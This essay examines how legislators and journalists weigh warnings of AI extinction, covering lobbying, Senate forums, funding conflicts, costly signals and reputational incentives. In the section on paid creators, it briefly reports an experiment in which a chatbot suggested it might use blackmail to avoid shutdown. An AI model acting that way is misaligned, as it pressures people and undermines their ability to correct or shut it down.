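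ControlAI's recruitment was impressive for a small group with an odd-sounding cause, though not exceptional among successful campaigns. Comparing it with those campaigns does not show why politicians signed. If 48.5% of those in roughly 160 meetings signed afterwards, briefings account for about 78 of the 125 signatures, and the other 47 or so must have come from politicians who had no briefing. Emails from constituents brought in five to ten signatures, and some lawmakers signed because colleagues had.

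Companies also compete with campaigners for politicians' attention. lgonza and a co-author counted the AI meetings that ministers at Britain's science and technology department held from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and found nearly nine with industry for each one with anybody else. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37. Ministers may discount what a company says about its own products, but they will still know its arguments better than those of people who never got a meeting.

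### Stories and facts in 7,300 inboxes

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports a randomised test, which the ControlAI evidence lacks, although it did not test warnings of extinction. In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, political scientists at Purdue University, worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices an invitation to a webinar on AI policy.

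Each office received one of six emails at random. Some emails told a story, others gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails only described the think tank. Each type had two versions, one about economic and technological competition and one about ethics. The competition story described the rivalry between the United States and China, and the ethics story described Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

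The researchers measured engagement by whether anyone in the office clicked on a link, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. The economic and ethical versions did equally well.

The gap between 28% and 34% is too small to show that stories work better than expert information. With about 2,430 offices in each group, if 5% of the control group responded, there would be 122 responses to the control emails, 156 to expert information and 163 to stories. A difference of seven offices out of thousands could easily be chance. Stories did as well as expertise, which is surprising for a subject as technical as AI.

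Clicking a link doesn't show that a legislator believes what it says. Schiff and Schiff describe stories as "just as persuasive" in an article for a general audience, but they measured attention. A story that gets attention may not persuade. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that stories can weaken state legislators' support for childcare policies. The Schiffs also sent their emails a year before ChatGPT and under the name of a think tank. A legislator who gladly reads about a wrongful arrest might react quite differently to a stranger who predicts the end of the world.

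In the experiment, offices in well-resourced legislatures responded more than those in legislatures with short sessions and few staff, and legislators in states without AI laws responded more than those in states with them. Legislators with the least help probably need outside information most, but many may not have time to open the email.

### How policymakers find experts they trust

ControlAI and the Schiffs approached politicians who had not asked to hear from them. *Identifying Trustworthy Experts* (Haynes, Derrick and colleagues, 2012) studied what happens when officials seek advice. The researchers interviewed 18 civil servants, four current or former ministers and four ministerial advisers in Australia, all of whom had worked on public health.

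Over four fifths of the civil servants said they mainly found new researchers by asking people they knew, especially colleagues in government. This gives them some assurance, because somebody has already worked with the researcher. It also tends to lead them to experts who think like the people who recommended them, and several civil servants complained of seeing the same people on every committee.

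Six of the eight politicians and advisers used media profile as a guide. One said that a high profile was worth more than ten pages of publications, and an adviser said they would have no idea how to find an expert who was not prominent in the media. This is worrying because reporters often choose experts for convenience or because other reporters have already quoted them. García Martínez brings newspaper articles about AI risk to meetings with lawmakers, who often ask to keep them.

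The Australian policymakers looked for competence and integrity, which correspond roughly to the two parts of credibility. They also wanted what Haynes and colleagues call benevolence, meaning commitment to the government's policy. They valued independent researchers, but once they had settled on a policy, they seldom worked with anyone who was not "on our side". Benevolence makes an adviser safer to confide in, but it is not evidence that the adviser is right. Ministers may prefer LeCun if they want to attract AI companies, or Bengio if they are drafting a safety bill, for reasons unrelated to what either knows.

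Half of the politicians and advisers and a third of the civil servants also disliked researchers who "came out with guns blazing", particularly if they made wild predictions. This is a problem for anyone who believes that AI might kill everyone, because an honest account of that belief sounds like a wild prediction. García Martínez recommends that advocates state how sure they are and admit what lies outside their expertise. Admitting some ignorance may also help them stand out in Parliament, where many people are confident.

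The Australian study had only 26 participants, and the researchers found them through public health scientists who had seen them use research, so other politicians may care less about evidence. But Political Science Now's *Does Expert Opinion Matter to Politicians* reports that in a larger experiment by the political scientist Nathan Lee, local and state policymakers in the United States moved towards expert opinion even when it contradicted their earlier preferences. Expert opinion should help most where experts largely agree, and they do not largely agree about the risk of extinction from AI.

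Legislators could fall back on party loyalty when deciding whom to believe. García Martínez expected Conservative and Labour politicians to react differently, but thought personal background mattered more, such as a degree in computer science, an interest in environmental problems or a child who works in technology. In the American survey of local officials, Democrats and Republicans expected broadly similar effects from AI but disagreed more about what governments should do. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators for *How New Issues Become Polarized* and found that early AI policymaking had looked bipartisan, though they describe ways that can change. If it does, legislators may start to judge AI experts by which party likes them.

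### Choosing witnesses for a hearing

The choice of witnesses can determine much of what members hear at a congressional hearing. Committee staff find possible witnesses and often interview them before the chair sends invitations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015), some committees try to have every reasonable view represented, while others invite only people with particular views. Committees can also arrange the order of witnesses so that one responds to another.

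The minority party in the House of Representatives has a right to call its own witnesses on at least one day of hearings. It rarely needs to use this right, because the majority usually invites some of the people the minority suggests (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

Staff can't easily find out in advance how much a witness knows, but they can see where the witness works. *How Are Politicians Informed* (Ban, Park and You) classified the employers of more than 700,000 witnesses who testified to Congress between 1960 and 2018. About 25% came from federal agencies, 17% from business and 8% from universities and think tanks.

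Committees call more researchers as witnesses when they are exploring a subject without a bill. Once there is a bill, they call more trade associations, unions and membership groups, partly to learn what the bill would do and partly to build a case for it. A scientist who wants to influence AI law would therefore have a better chance of being called before there is a bill.

Committees also seem to need some expertise of their own to find experts. Ban and colleagues found that after Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, the committees that had relied most on advice from within Congress called far fewer outside scientists, rather than more to make up for the loss.

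Legislators may invite witnesses to testify without believing them or even asking them serious questions. *Scientists in Congress*, by Ban, Park and You, compares how often members asked analytical questions with how often they grandstanded, or used their time to make a political point. Members of both parties grandstanded more when they questioned researchers, especially researchers from think tanks. Republicans did so more than Democrats and asked fewer analytical questions, particularly of university scholars.

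A Senate hearing on AI regulation on 25 July 2023 shows how much the choice of witnesses matters. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) names the witnesses as Russell, Bengio and Amodei. All three were extremely well qualified, and all three warned of severe danger. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, praised their views as objective and based on facts. A senator who learned about AI only from that hearing might have concluded that experts agreed.

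### The Senate's "doomsday" forum

Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader of the Senate, thought hearings were too slow for AI. In 2023 he and three other senators held nine private forums, where invited guests talked to senators and to one another. The eighth, on 6 December, was about long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios". Schumer listed some hard questions, such as whether AI could surpass the smartest people, and left them to the experts in the room, saying, "Thankfully, we don't have to answer these questions ourselves" (Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*).

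*US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists 17 participants. Seven came from companies or investment firms, including Anthropic and OpenAI, five from universities, and five from a union, think tanks and other non-profits. They included Bengio, Russell and the sceptic Andrew Ng. Malo Bourgon, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was also there advising senators, eight months after people in the White House briefing room had laughed at a warning from the institute.

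The guest list was more varied than the panel in July, but Schumer's first question made poor use of it. He asked everyone to give their p(doom), and a matching figure for hope, in 30 seconds or less. One participant called this "surreal", according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023), and the answers varied widely. At that pace, all seventeen people could reply within nine minutes, but none had time to explain where their numbers came from. Schumer would not reveal his own. He learned that some guests were less alarmed than he had expected, but senators still had no way to tell whose number deserved more weight.

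Some of the guests also disliked the question. Bourgon gave a figure in double digits but saw little use in making it more exact, since he would find even a one in six chance unacceptable. Russell objected that the risk, unlike the weather, depends on what people decide to do, so it makes little sense to ask for a number without saying which decisions it assumes. The question persisted, and in September 2026 Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* called p(doom) "a gut-level question for lawmakers".

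Russell said that several people at a meeting had put the risk at zero, and that they were almost exactly the ones with a financial interest in AI. If so, a senator would have good reason to discount their answers. But the meeting was private and Russell was a participant with strong views, so his account is not enough to establish the pattern.

Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, was among the sceptics. She declined to give a number and said her estimate was about the same as for other hypothetical, unproven risks. In her written testimony, Omaar (2023) objected to the phrase "God-like AI", which an investor had popularised. She argued that such language suggests arrogant scientists meddling with forces beyond them, and distracts people from the facts. Her main comparison was with the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva.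 Newspapers had spread the fear that it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth, and some physicists had written papers on the possibility, but this did not happen.

Omaar's comparison is a useful warning against trusting a claim because it is dramatic and has scientists' names attached, but it is weaker as evidence about AI. Physicists could check the fear that the collider would create dangerous black holes against nature, because cosmic rays with more energy than the collider produces have struck the Earth for billions of years without destroying it. Nobody has a similar record of what happens when people build machines more intelligent than themselves.

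Omaar wrote that some experts warned of the danger and others dismissed it, and that policymakers could not know which group was right, so they would have to deal with the possibility. She suggested an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial life, that would devise tests for AI with general human-level abilities and plan what to do if somebody built it. A senator who could not choose between Omaar and Russell could still have voted to fund the institute. But if it only watched for such an AI, it would not have addressed Russell's complaint that nobody in the room claimed to know how to control one.

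## When do money and motives discredit a warning?

A source who would gain from being believed deserves less trust on claims backed only by their word. Russell applied this reasoning when he said that the people who put the risk at zero were almost exactly those with money in AI. Critics apply it to people who warn, accusing the frontier labs of advertising, seeking rules that hurt competitors, and distracting from the harm AI already does. They also accuse philanthropists of paying for voices that all say the same thing.

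A motive can't show that a warning is false, because people sometimes profit from true ones. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, hoped to sell substitutes when it came to support international limits on the chemicals in the 1980s, but CFCs really were damaging the ozone layer.

### Warnings as advertising

A company that says its product could wipe out humanity is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Richard Seymour makes this charge in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). On this view, the warning implies that AI is worth an enormous investment and that responsible people should be in charge of it. Seymour borrows the term "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who uses it for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype." The linguist Emily Bender made a similar charge in 2023, just after the one-sentence statement on extinction. According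 to CJR, she compared the warnings to a Scooby-Doo monster that is unmasked as an ordinary villain.

The warnings have not ruined Anthropic's business. Its revenue reportedly reached a rate of $65 billion a year in August 2026, more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025 (Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). In November it sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. But the warnings may not explain this success. Kahn attributes much of the revenue growth to demand for Anthropic's coding tools, and investors have also put large sums into Nvidia, which does not warn that AI may kill everyone.

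AI risk warnings annoy many of the people the labs need, which counts against reading them as a sales pitch. Some investors think the warnings do harm. In August, the investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei was turning the public against AI and feeding opposition to data centres. AI shares fell during the September warnings. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that by October lawmakers saw the industry's leaders as a serious political liability.

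A lab's warnings may benefit it commercially by helping it recruit. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of Anthropic's staff joined because it was known for some responsible practice. Skilled researchers are scarce, so a reputation for taking danger seriously is very valuable to a lab, whether or not its leaders cultivate it for that reason.

Seymour accepts that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, and Evan Hubinger, who still works there, believe what they say. But he argues that the belief suits the company, on the reasoning that if careful people don't build AI, reckless people will. A person can hold such a belief honestly and still have examined it less closely than an unwelcome one. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, goes further, arguing that working in the industry makes people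 less reliable commentators on it. That may be true of their forecasts, but it is a poor rule for facts about the labs, which insiders can learn first. For example, OpenAI's staff saw an agent using a message board in May 2026, and outsiders learned of it in August.

Seymour also argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, and that talk of its "goals" confuses a pattern in its behaviour with a cause. This argument would be just as good or bad if the labs had nothing to sell, so a reporter should take it to someone who studies AI models. That person might reply that a chess program beats people even though it doesn't want to win in any human sense.

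The charge that AI risk warnings are advertising does not easily explain where the warnings came from, since I. J. Good and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave versions of them long before any frontier lab existed. The charge more plausibly explains why the heads of AI labs repeat them so willingly.

### Rules that hurt competitors

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes rules for its own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. The best-known person to accuse Anthropic of this is David Sacks, an investor who was the White House's AI czar until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's science and technology council.

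On 30 November 2026 Amodei published an outline of a law for frontier labs. It would require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators working inside the labs. Labs would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sacks called the plan obvious regulatory capture. He argued that the requirements impose fixed costs that big labs can absorb, and that the plan would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use.

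The argument from fixed costs is a good one. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a lab with revenue of $65 billion would spend one dollar in every 6,500 on it, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend half its revenue. The lab might happily pay that much to drive the start-up out of the market.

Amodei had already replied to this charge in an August post on X. He wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier labs and help smaller competitors. California's law on frontier AI exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, so the start-up in the example would pay nothing. He also wanted limits on pace to apply only to the very best models, which would give everyone else time to catch up.

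Lawfare notes that start-ups say such rules can still harm them. Those that build products on a frontier lab's models would suffer if those models were delayed, and some hope to outgrow the exemption. Exempting small developers to prevent capture may also exempt some dangerous models. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, which people can download and customise until few safeguards remain.

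Sacks had put the charge differently in September, after Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks said the labs could avoid building superintelligence simply by agreeing among themselves not to. He told them to stop asking for an antitrust exemption, which he said would let them form a cartel, and for an approval process that would replace product liability.

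This is a fair challenge, because a lab has not yet given anything up if it offers to slow down only if everyone else has to. But a sincere lab chief could also want a rule that binds everyone. A fisherman who fears that the stock will collapse gains little by staying in port while the other boats go out. He would ask for a quota, but so would a fisherman who only wanted to keep newcomers out, so the request alone isn't enough to tell which motive is behind it.

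Some supporters of regulation also distrust Anthropic's motives. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is a fool for saying that no rules are needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, likewise objects to letting the industry police itself. On the right, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that more regulation would probably entrench Anthropic.

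Stories about motives also spread easily without evidence. Baker said on a podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Anthropic's head of communications called this "complete and utter nonsense". Baker then thanked an Anthropic employee for the correction, but still said the story was believable because it fitted Amodei's public messaging. Unless a reporter can trace such a quotation to someone who heard it firsthand, it is evidence only of what Amodei's critics find plausible.

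Legislators can judge the bill without knowing Amodei's motives by checking which companies it covers, what compliance would cost them and who chooses the evaluators. Kahn compares AI rules to food safety rules. Big restaurant chains probably comply more easily than small ones, but San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and its diners are better off with the rules. The comparison supports some regulation, though it doesn't show that Amodei's version is the right one.

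### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published by The Intercept on 14 September 2026, Lennard declines to guess what the executives believe. She argues that either way, talk of existential risk is a convenient way to avoid dealing with the harm their products already do. She also finds the timing suspicious, because the warnings came just as people across the political spectrum were uniting against data centres and some schools were banning AI. Showing that the executives are sincere would do little to rebut this version of the charge, because it concerns the effect of their warnings.

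In a study published in April 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, measured how headlines about AI affect people's concerns about its risks. AlphaGalileo's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes their three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI. The headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of catastrophe but did not make them less concerned about present harms. Overall, respondents worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe.

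The experiments are good evidence against the simplest form of the charge, that a frightened public forgets about biased algorithms. They are weaker evidence about legislatures and newsrooms. A person can worry about both problems at once, but a committee that spends a morning on runaway AI has less time for facial recognition.

Ted Lieu, the congressman who signed the 2023 statement, told Politico later that year that people who warned of existential threats believed what they were saying, but complained that very few of them asked him to regulate biased facial recognition.

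Even so, extinction has not dominated the agenda. Only one of Schumer's nine forums was about doomsday scenarios, and about 7% of the articles on harm from AI that Allaham and colleagues analysed mentioned existential risk. Those figures are from 2024 or earlier, so they don't cover the period after September 2026, when extinction was in the news far more often.

Left-wing writers disagree about the distraction charge as well. On the day Lennard's article appeared, The Nation published Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), which urges readers to be afraid and calls for aggressive regulation. The two positions are compatible in practice when one rule serves both purposes. For example, a law that made labs publish their test results would help people worried about bias as well as people worried about loss of control. The two concerns would compete if a government had only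 one team of inspectors and had to choose what to inspect.

### Philanthropy in Congress, newsrooms and online video

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks (Bordelon, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, 2023). Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna provided most of Open Philanthropy's money. Politico described a network that pushed policymakers to focus on long-term risks, and warned that this might benefit leading AI companies with ties to the network. According to Fortune (2023), the three senators working most closely with Schumer on AI all had such fellows: Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young.

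Much of the money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains the fellows and helps place them for a year or two. Open Philanthropy gave it $2.9 million to start, and another of the couple's organisations gave $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon says it aims to supply government with people who understand technology (The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*). Congress lacks such people, especially since it closed its own technology office.

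This arrangement can distort what a senator hears even if every fellow gives honest advice, because a funder can choose people who already share its outlook. The senator may then mistake their agreement for the general view of experts. A second Politico article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, quotes a researcher who thought Washington had skipped the question "Is there risk?" and gone straight to what to do about it. The article also reports that RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity, and helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI.

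Alexander Berger, who ran Open Philanthropy, replied that experts disagree about AI and that people should weigh the arguments. He recalled that critics once called the organisation's pandemic work speculative, and that after COVID-19 the organisation wished it had started sooner. Samuel Hammond, an ally of the movement, said it deserved credit for preparing before anyone else was interested.

The donors' investments are harder to defend than their opinions. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, an early employee of Skype, are among the most influential funders of AI safety work, and both invested early in Anthropic. If strict rules helped Anthropic, the two men could profit from the advice they had paid for. But they might just as well have invested because they thought Anthropic was the safest lab. An official who hears from a fellow should at least know about the investment.

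#### The dispute over Tarbell fellows

In autumn 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against non-profits that criticised it. OpenAI complained privately to NBC, though not about the facts. Tani (2025) explains in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism had paid the reporter through a fellowship. One of Tarbell's funders was the Future of Life Institute, which the story mentioned. NBC added a note disclosing the connection.

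Tarbell has also placed or supported journalists at Bloomberg, Time, The Verge and the Los Angeles Times. Tarbell's other backers include Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Tarbell says it never directs coverage, and people at several of the outlets confirmed to Tani that their own editors supervise the fellows. Tani still thought editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. A media ethics expert he approached declined to comment because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

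NBC should have disclosed the link from the start so that readers could have looked more closely at how the story treated the Future of Life Institute. But legal threats leave letters and court papers, and if these confirm the story, it doesn't matter who paid the reporter. Funding matters more for choices that leave no documents, such as which stories to pursue and which experts to call. To detect bias in those choices, researchers would have to compare many articles by Tarbell fellows with their colleagues' articles on the same subjects.

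AI companies also give newsrooms money. OpenAI announced a $5 million partnership with the American Journalism Project in 2023. OpenAI and Microsoft later backed a $10 million programme at several big-city newspapers (Nieman Lab's *The Lenfest Institute launches $10 million AI news program for big-city dailies* (2024)). These grants pay for newspapers to use AI, not to write about it, so they influence coverage less directly than paying a reporter's salary might. A publisher that depends on them may still be reluctant to offend the donor.

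#### Paid creators

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a reprint of an April 2026 Washington Post report, describes how AI safety groups pay people with large online audiences. ControlAI's own videos drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid YouTube collaboration drew 1.6 million and a ControlAI-sponsored episode of the science show SciShow drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. Another programme, the Frame Fellowship, required creators to devote 60% of their output over eight weeks to AI's effects on society, which could include its effects on jobs as well as catastrophic risks.

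If one organisation suggested the same warning to five creators, their videos provide little more evidence than the organisation's own website. However, creators who are paid to carry a warning do not always believe it. Hank Green, whose show ran a sponsored episode, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".

Pursuing views distorts the message even without a sponsor. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI danger, posted one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail from Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

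### The money against regulation

The same questions apply to people who say the danger is exaggerated. In 2024 IBM and Meta led a loose lobbying campaign against strict AI rules, joined by Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch, according to a Politico report quoted in *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. Lieu, who had called himself "freaked out" by advanced AI a year earlier, told Politico that he would need to know what specific harm a law was meant to stop. The lobbyists may have influenced him, but that is also a sensible question for a legislator to ask.

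By 2026 the AI industry was spending heavily on elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums. Leading the Future began with more than $100 million and aims to defeat candidates who support the strictest AI rules, according to a Politico profile quoted in *Big Money Moves to Block AI Regulations*. Another group, the Innovation Council, planned to spend $100 million supporting Trump's AI policy, with Sacks's endorsement (Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign*). Sacks has also started his own super PAC.

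One target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. One of Leading the Future's committees spent more than $4.4 million against him, according to *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter that cites federal election filings. The advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that helps with deportations, although a Palantir co-founder was among the network's backers. The advertisements did not argue that AI is safe, and voters would have learned nothing about AI from them. Other politicians may have concluded that supporting AI rules could draw similar spending against them.

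Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, is among the backers of Leading the Future, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. Yet on 30 November 2026 he and Altman published a memo calling for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become. The donation and the memo could be consistent if he wants one federal rule instead of a patchwork of state laws, or he may have changed his mind since donating. Either way, a reporter who quotes the memo should also mention the donation.

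Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, said in 2023 that the money for AI policy staff was overwhelmingly on the side of those warning about AI risk. That no longer describes AI politics as a whole, because both sides now have rich backers with investments in AI. A listener who rejected every source with a funder who has a stake in AI would have few people left to consult. It makes more sense to give both sides less weight and look for claims that don't depend on either side's word.

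### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act that shows sincerity because an insincere person would not make the sacrifice it requires. Speaking takes little sacrifice, particularly for someone whose employer approves of what they say.

Suppose a listener thinks a speaker is equally likely to be sincere or insincere, and imagines 100 speakers of each kind. If a warning costs nothing, perhaps 90 of the sincere speakers and 60 of the insincere ones would give it. Of the 150 people who warn, 90 are sincere, so hearing the warning raises the chance of sincerity from 50% to 60%. If warning means giving up a fortune, perhaps only 30 of the sincere speakers and 3 of the insincere ones would do it. Of those 33 people, 30 are sincere, or 91%. The costly warning is stronger evidence of sincerity, even though most sincere people would not give it.

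Making no financial sacrifice is only weak evidence that a speaker is insincere, because many people with real fears have financial obligations. In the same numbers, 70 sincere speakers and 97 insincere ones make no such sacrifice, so the chance that such a speaker is sincere falls only from 50% to 42%.

#### Kokotajlo's equity

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI governance, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly as AI became more powerful. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and its exit documents warned that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign. He told The New York Times that his shares were worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth.

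After Vox reported on the agreements in May, OpenAI said that it would not take back anyone's shares and released former employees from their promise of silence, so Kokotajlo lost nothing. This hardly weakens the evidence that he was sincere, because he believed that he would lose the money when he refused to sign. Few people would risk most of what they own for attention or in the hope that the company would back down, so he very probably meant what he said.

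Someone who signed the agreement and kept quiet might have been just as worried as Kokotajlo, so the silence of most former employees in early 2024 was poor evidence that they trusted OpenAI.

Other people who resigned gave up less, or it is harder to judge what they gave up. The commentator Doyle lists several of them. Hinton left Google in 2023, but he was 75 and already famous. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, saying that safety had taken second place to products, and soon had a job at Anthropic. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, quit in February 2026, saying that "the world is in peril", and planned to study poetry. Sharma's new career is probably the least lucrative of the three, so his resignation is the hardest to explain as self-interest.

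Companies can send costly signals too. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and VandeHei and Allen report that it delayed training its next model by six weeks. Outsiders can't easily estimate what the delay cost, since Anthropic went on selling its existing models. Karpf observed that Amodei was very worried about AI, but not enough to postpone the sale of shares. That counts against Amodei a little, but a sincere person who thought rivals were less careful would also want money to stay ahead of them.

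Sceptics have fewer chances to show sincerity in this way. An investor who calls the danger science fiction usually loses nothing by saying so. The closest equivalent would be a researcher who lives on grants from AI safety donors and says publicly that the danger is overblown. Two biosecurity researchers came close when they told Politico that they had seen little or no evidence that AI models significantly raise the risk of biological attacks. They stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation from funders, which removed the personal risk that would have shown readers they were sincere.

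#### Sincere people can be wrong

Giving up money shows that a person believes something, but it isn't evidence that the belief is true. For example, many people have sold their houses because a preacher wrongly told them the world was about to end.

Goldman's earlier example shows how much sincerity can contribute. A listener who gave a claim a 10% chance raised this to 31% (more exactly, 30.8%) on learning that a fairly reliable expert believed it. Suppose that an insincere expert would say the same thing whatever the facts, so that his word leaves the estimate at 10%. If the listener is 60% sure that the expert is sincere, the estimate should be about 22.5%:

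0.6 × 30.8% + 0.4 × 10% ≈ 22.5%

If a sacrifice makes the listener 91% sure that the expert is honest, the listener's estimate rises to 29%. No sacrifice could raise it above 31%, which is the estimate the listener would reach if certain of the expert's honesty. To go higher, the listener needs a more reliable expert, a second independent one or some evidence about AI itself.

### "Not a safe AI company"

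On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction that Amodei signed, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The Center also pointed out that in February Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause on its own if necessary. A company that keeps such a commitment may lose its lead, so keeping it is some evidence that the company means its warnings. Dropping it gave outsiders a reason to put less trust in Anthropic's warnings about the pace of AI development.

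In his essay of 30 November, Amodei argues that a leading lab can pull others towards safer practices, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Readers can't test that promise until Anthropic itself reaches that conclusion, which would go against its business interests.

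The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. Max Tegmark, who has warned of AI catastrophe since 2014, signed the statement, as did Steven Pinker, a psychologist who has long doubted that AI will escape human control. Tegmark can believe Amodei's warning about AI and still not trust him to build it.

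## What do reporters and officials stand to lose by taking a warning seriously?

Concern for their reputations can influence reporters' and officials' judgement as much as money influences the people who warn them. A reporter may look gullible for taking a warning seriously or complacent for dismissing it. Which does more harm to a reputation depends largely on what colleagues think at the time, so people may ridicule evidence one year and be alarmed by the same evidence in another.

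### Four outcomes

| Reporter or legislator | The warning proves right | The warning proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Backs the warning | Gets credit for foresight, if anyone remembers | Looks gullible |
| Dismisses the warning | Looks complacent, and may share the blame | Gets little credit, since nothing happened |

Ridicule for taking a warning seriously is immediate, as it was in the White House briefing room in 2023, while vindication may come after a legislator has retired. People who dismiss a warning can be blamed if a smaller disaster follows, but if AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to blame them. Concern for reputation therefore gives an official less reason to heed a warning of extinction than a warning of power cuts. If people act on a warning and prevent the disaster, the warning may also look wrong afterwards.

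Being wrong alone can also hurt a person's reputation more than being wrong with others. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1936 that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally." Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, modeled this idea mathematically, using managers who make investments one after another. In the model, able managers tend to reach the same conclusion because they all see part of the truth, while poor managers see only noise. Disagreeing with the previous manager therefore makes a manager look less able, so he may copy the earlier decision despite having good information against it. If the investment then fails, both managers can blame bad luck.

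In a comment on that paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that managers in the model would copy each other, except in some special cases, even if able managers were no more likely than poor ones to see the same thing as each other. Neither paper studied reporters, but an editor who can't check a claim about AI is in a similar position to the managers' employers, and can at least see whether rival newspapers are reporting it the same way.

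Suppose an official loses ten points of reputation for being wrong alone and one point for being wrong along with everyone else. When most colleagues dismiss a warning, backing it protects the official's reputation only if the warning is more than about 91% likely to be right. When most colleagues are alarmed, the official would be alone in dismissing it, so backing it is safer at any chance above about 9%. An official who thinks the warning is 50% likely to be right would therefore side with the majority in both cases.

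### Covid-19 and the year 2000

Early coverage of Covid-19 shows that dismissing a warning can be respectable even when the warning proves right. On 28 January 2020, BuzzFeed News advised readers in a headline to worry about the flu, not the coronavirus. The Washington Post ran a similar headline on 1 February, the same day the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, posted a rhyme saying that the risk was low for the coronavirus and high for the flu. Flu was the bigger threat to Americans that day, since the country had fewer than ten confirmed coronavirus cases, but readers could not tell from this whether the disease would spread.

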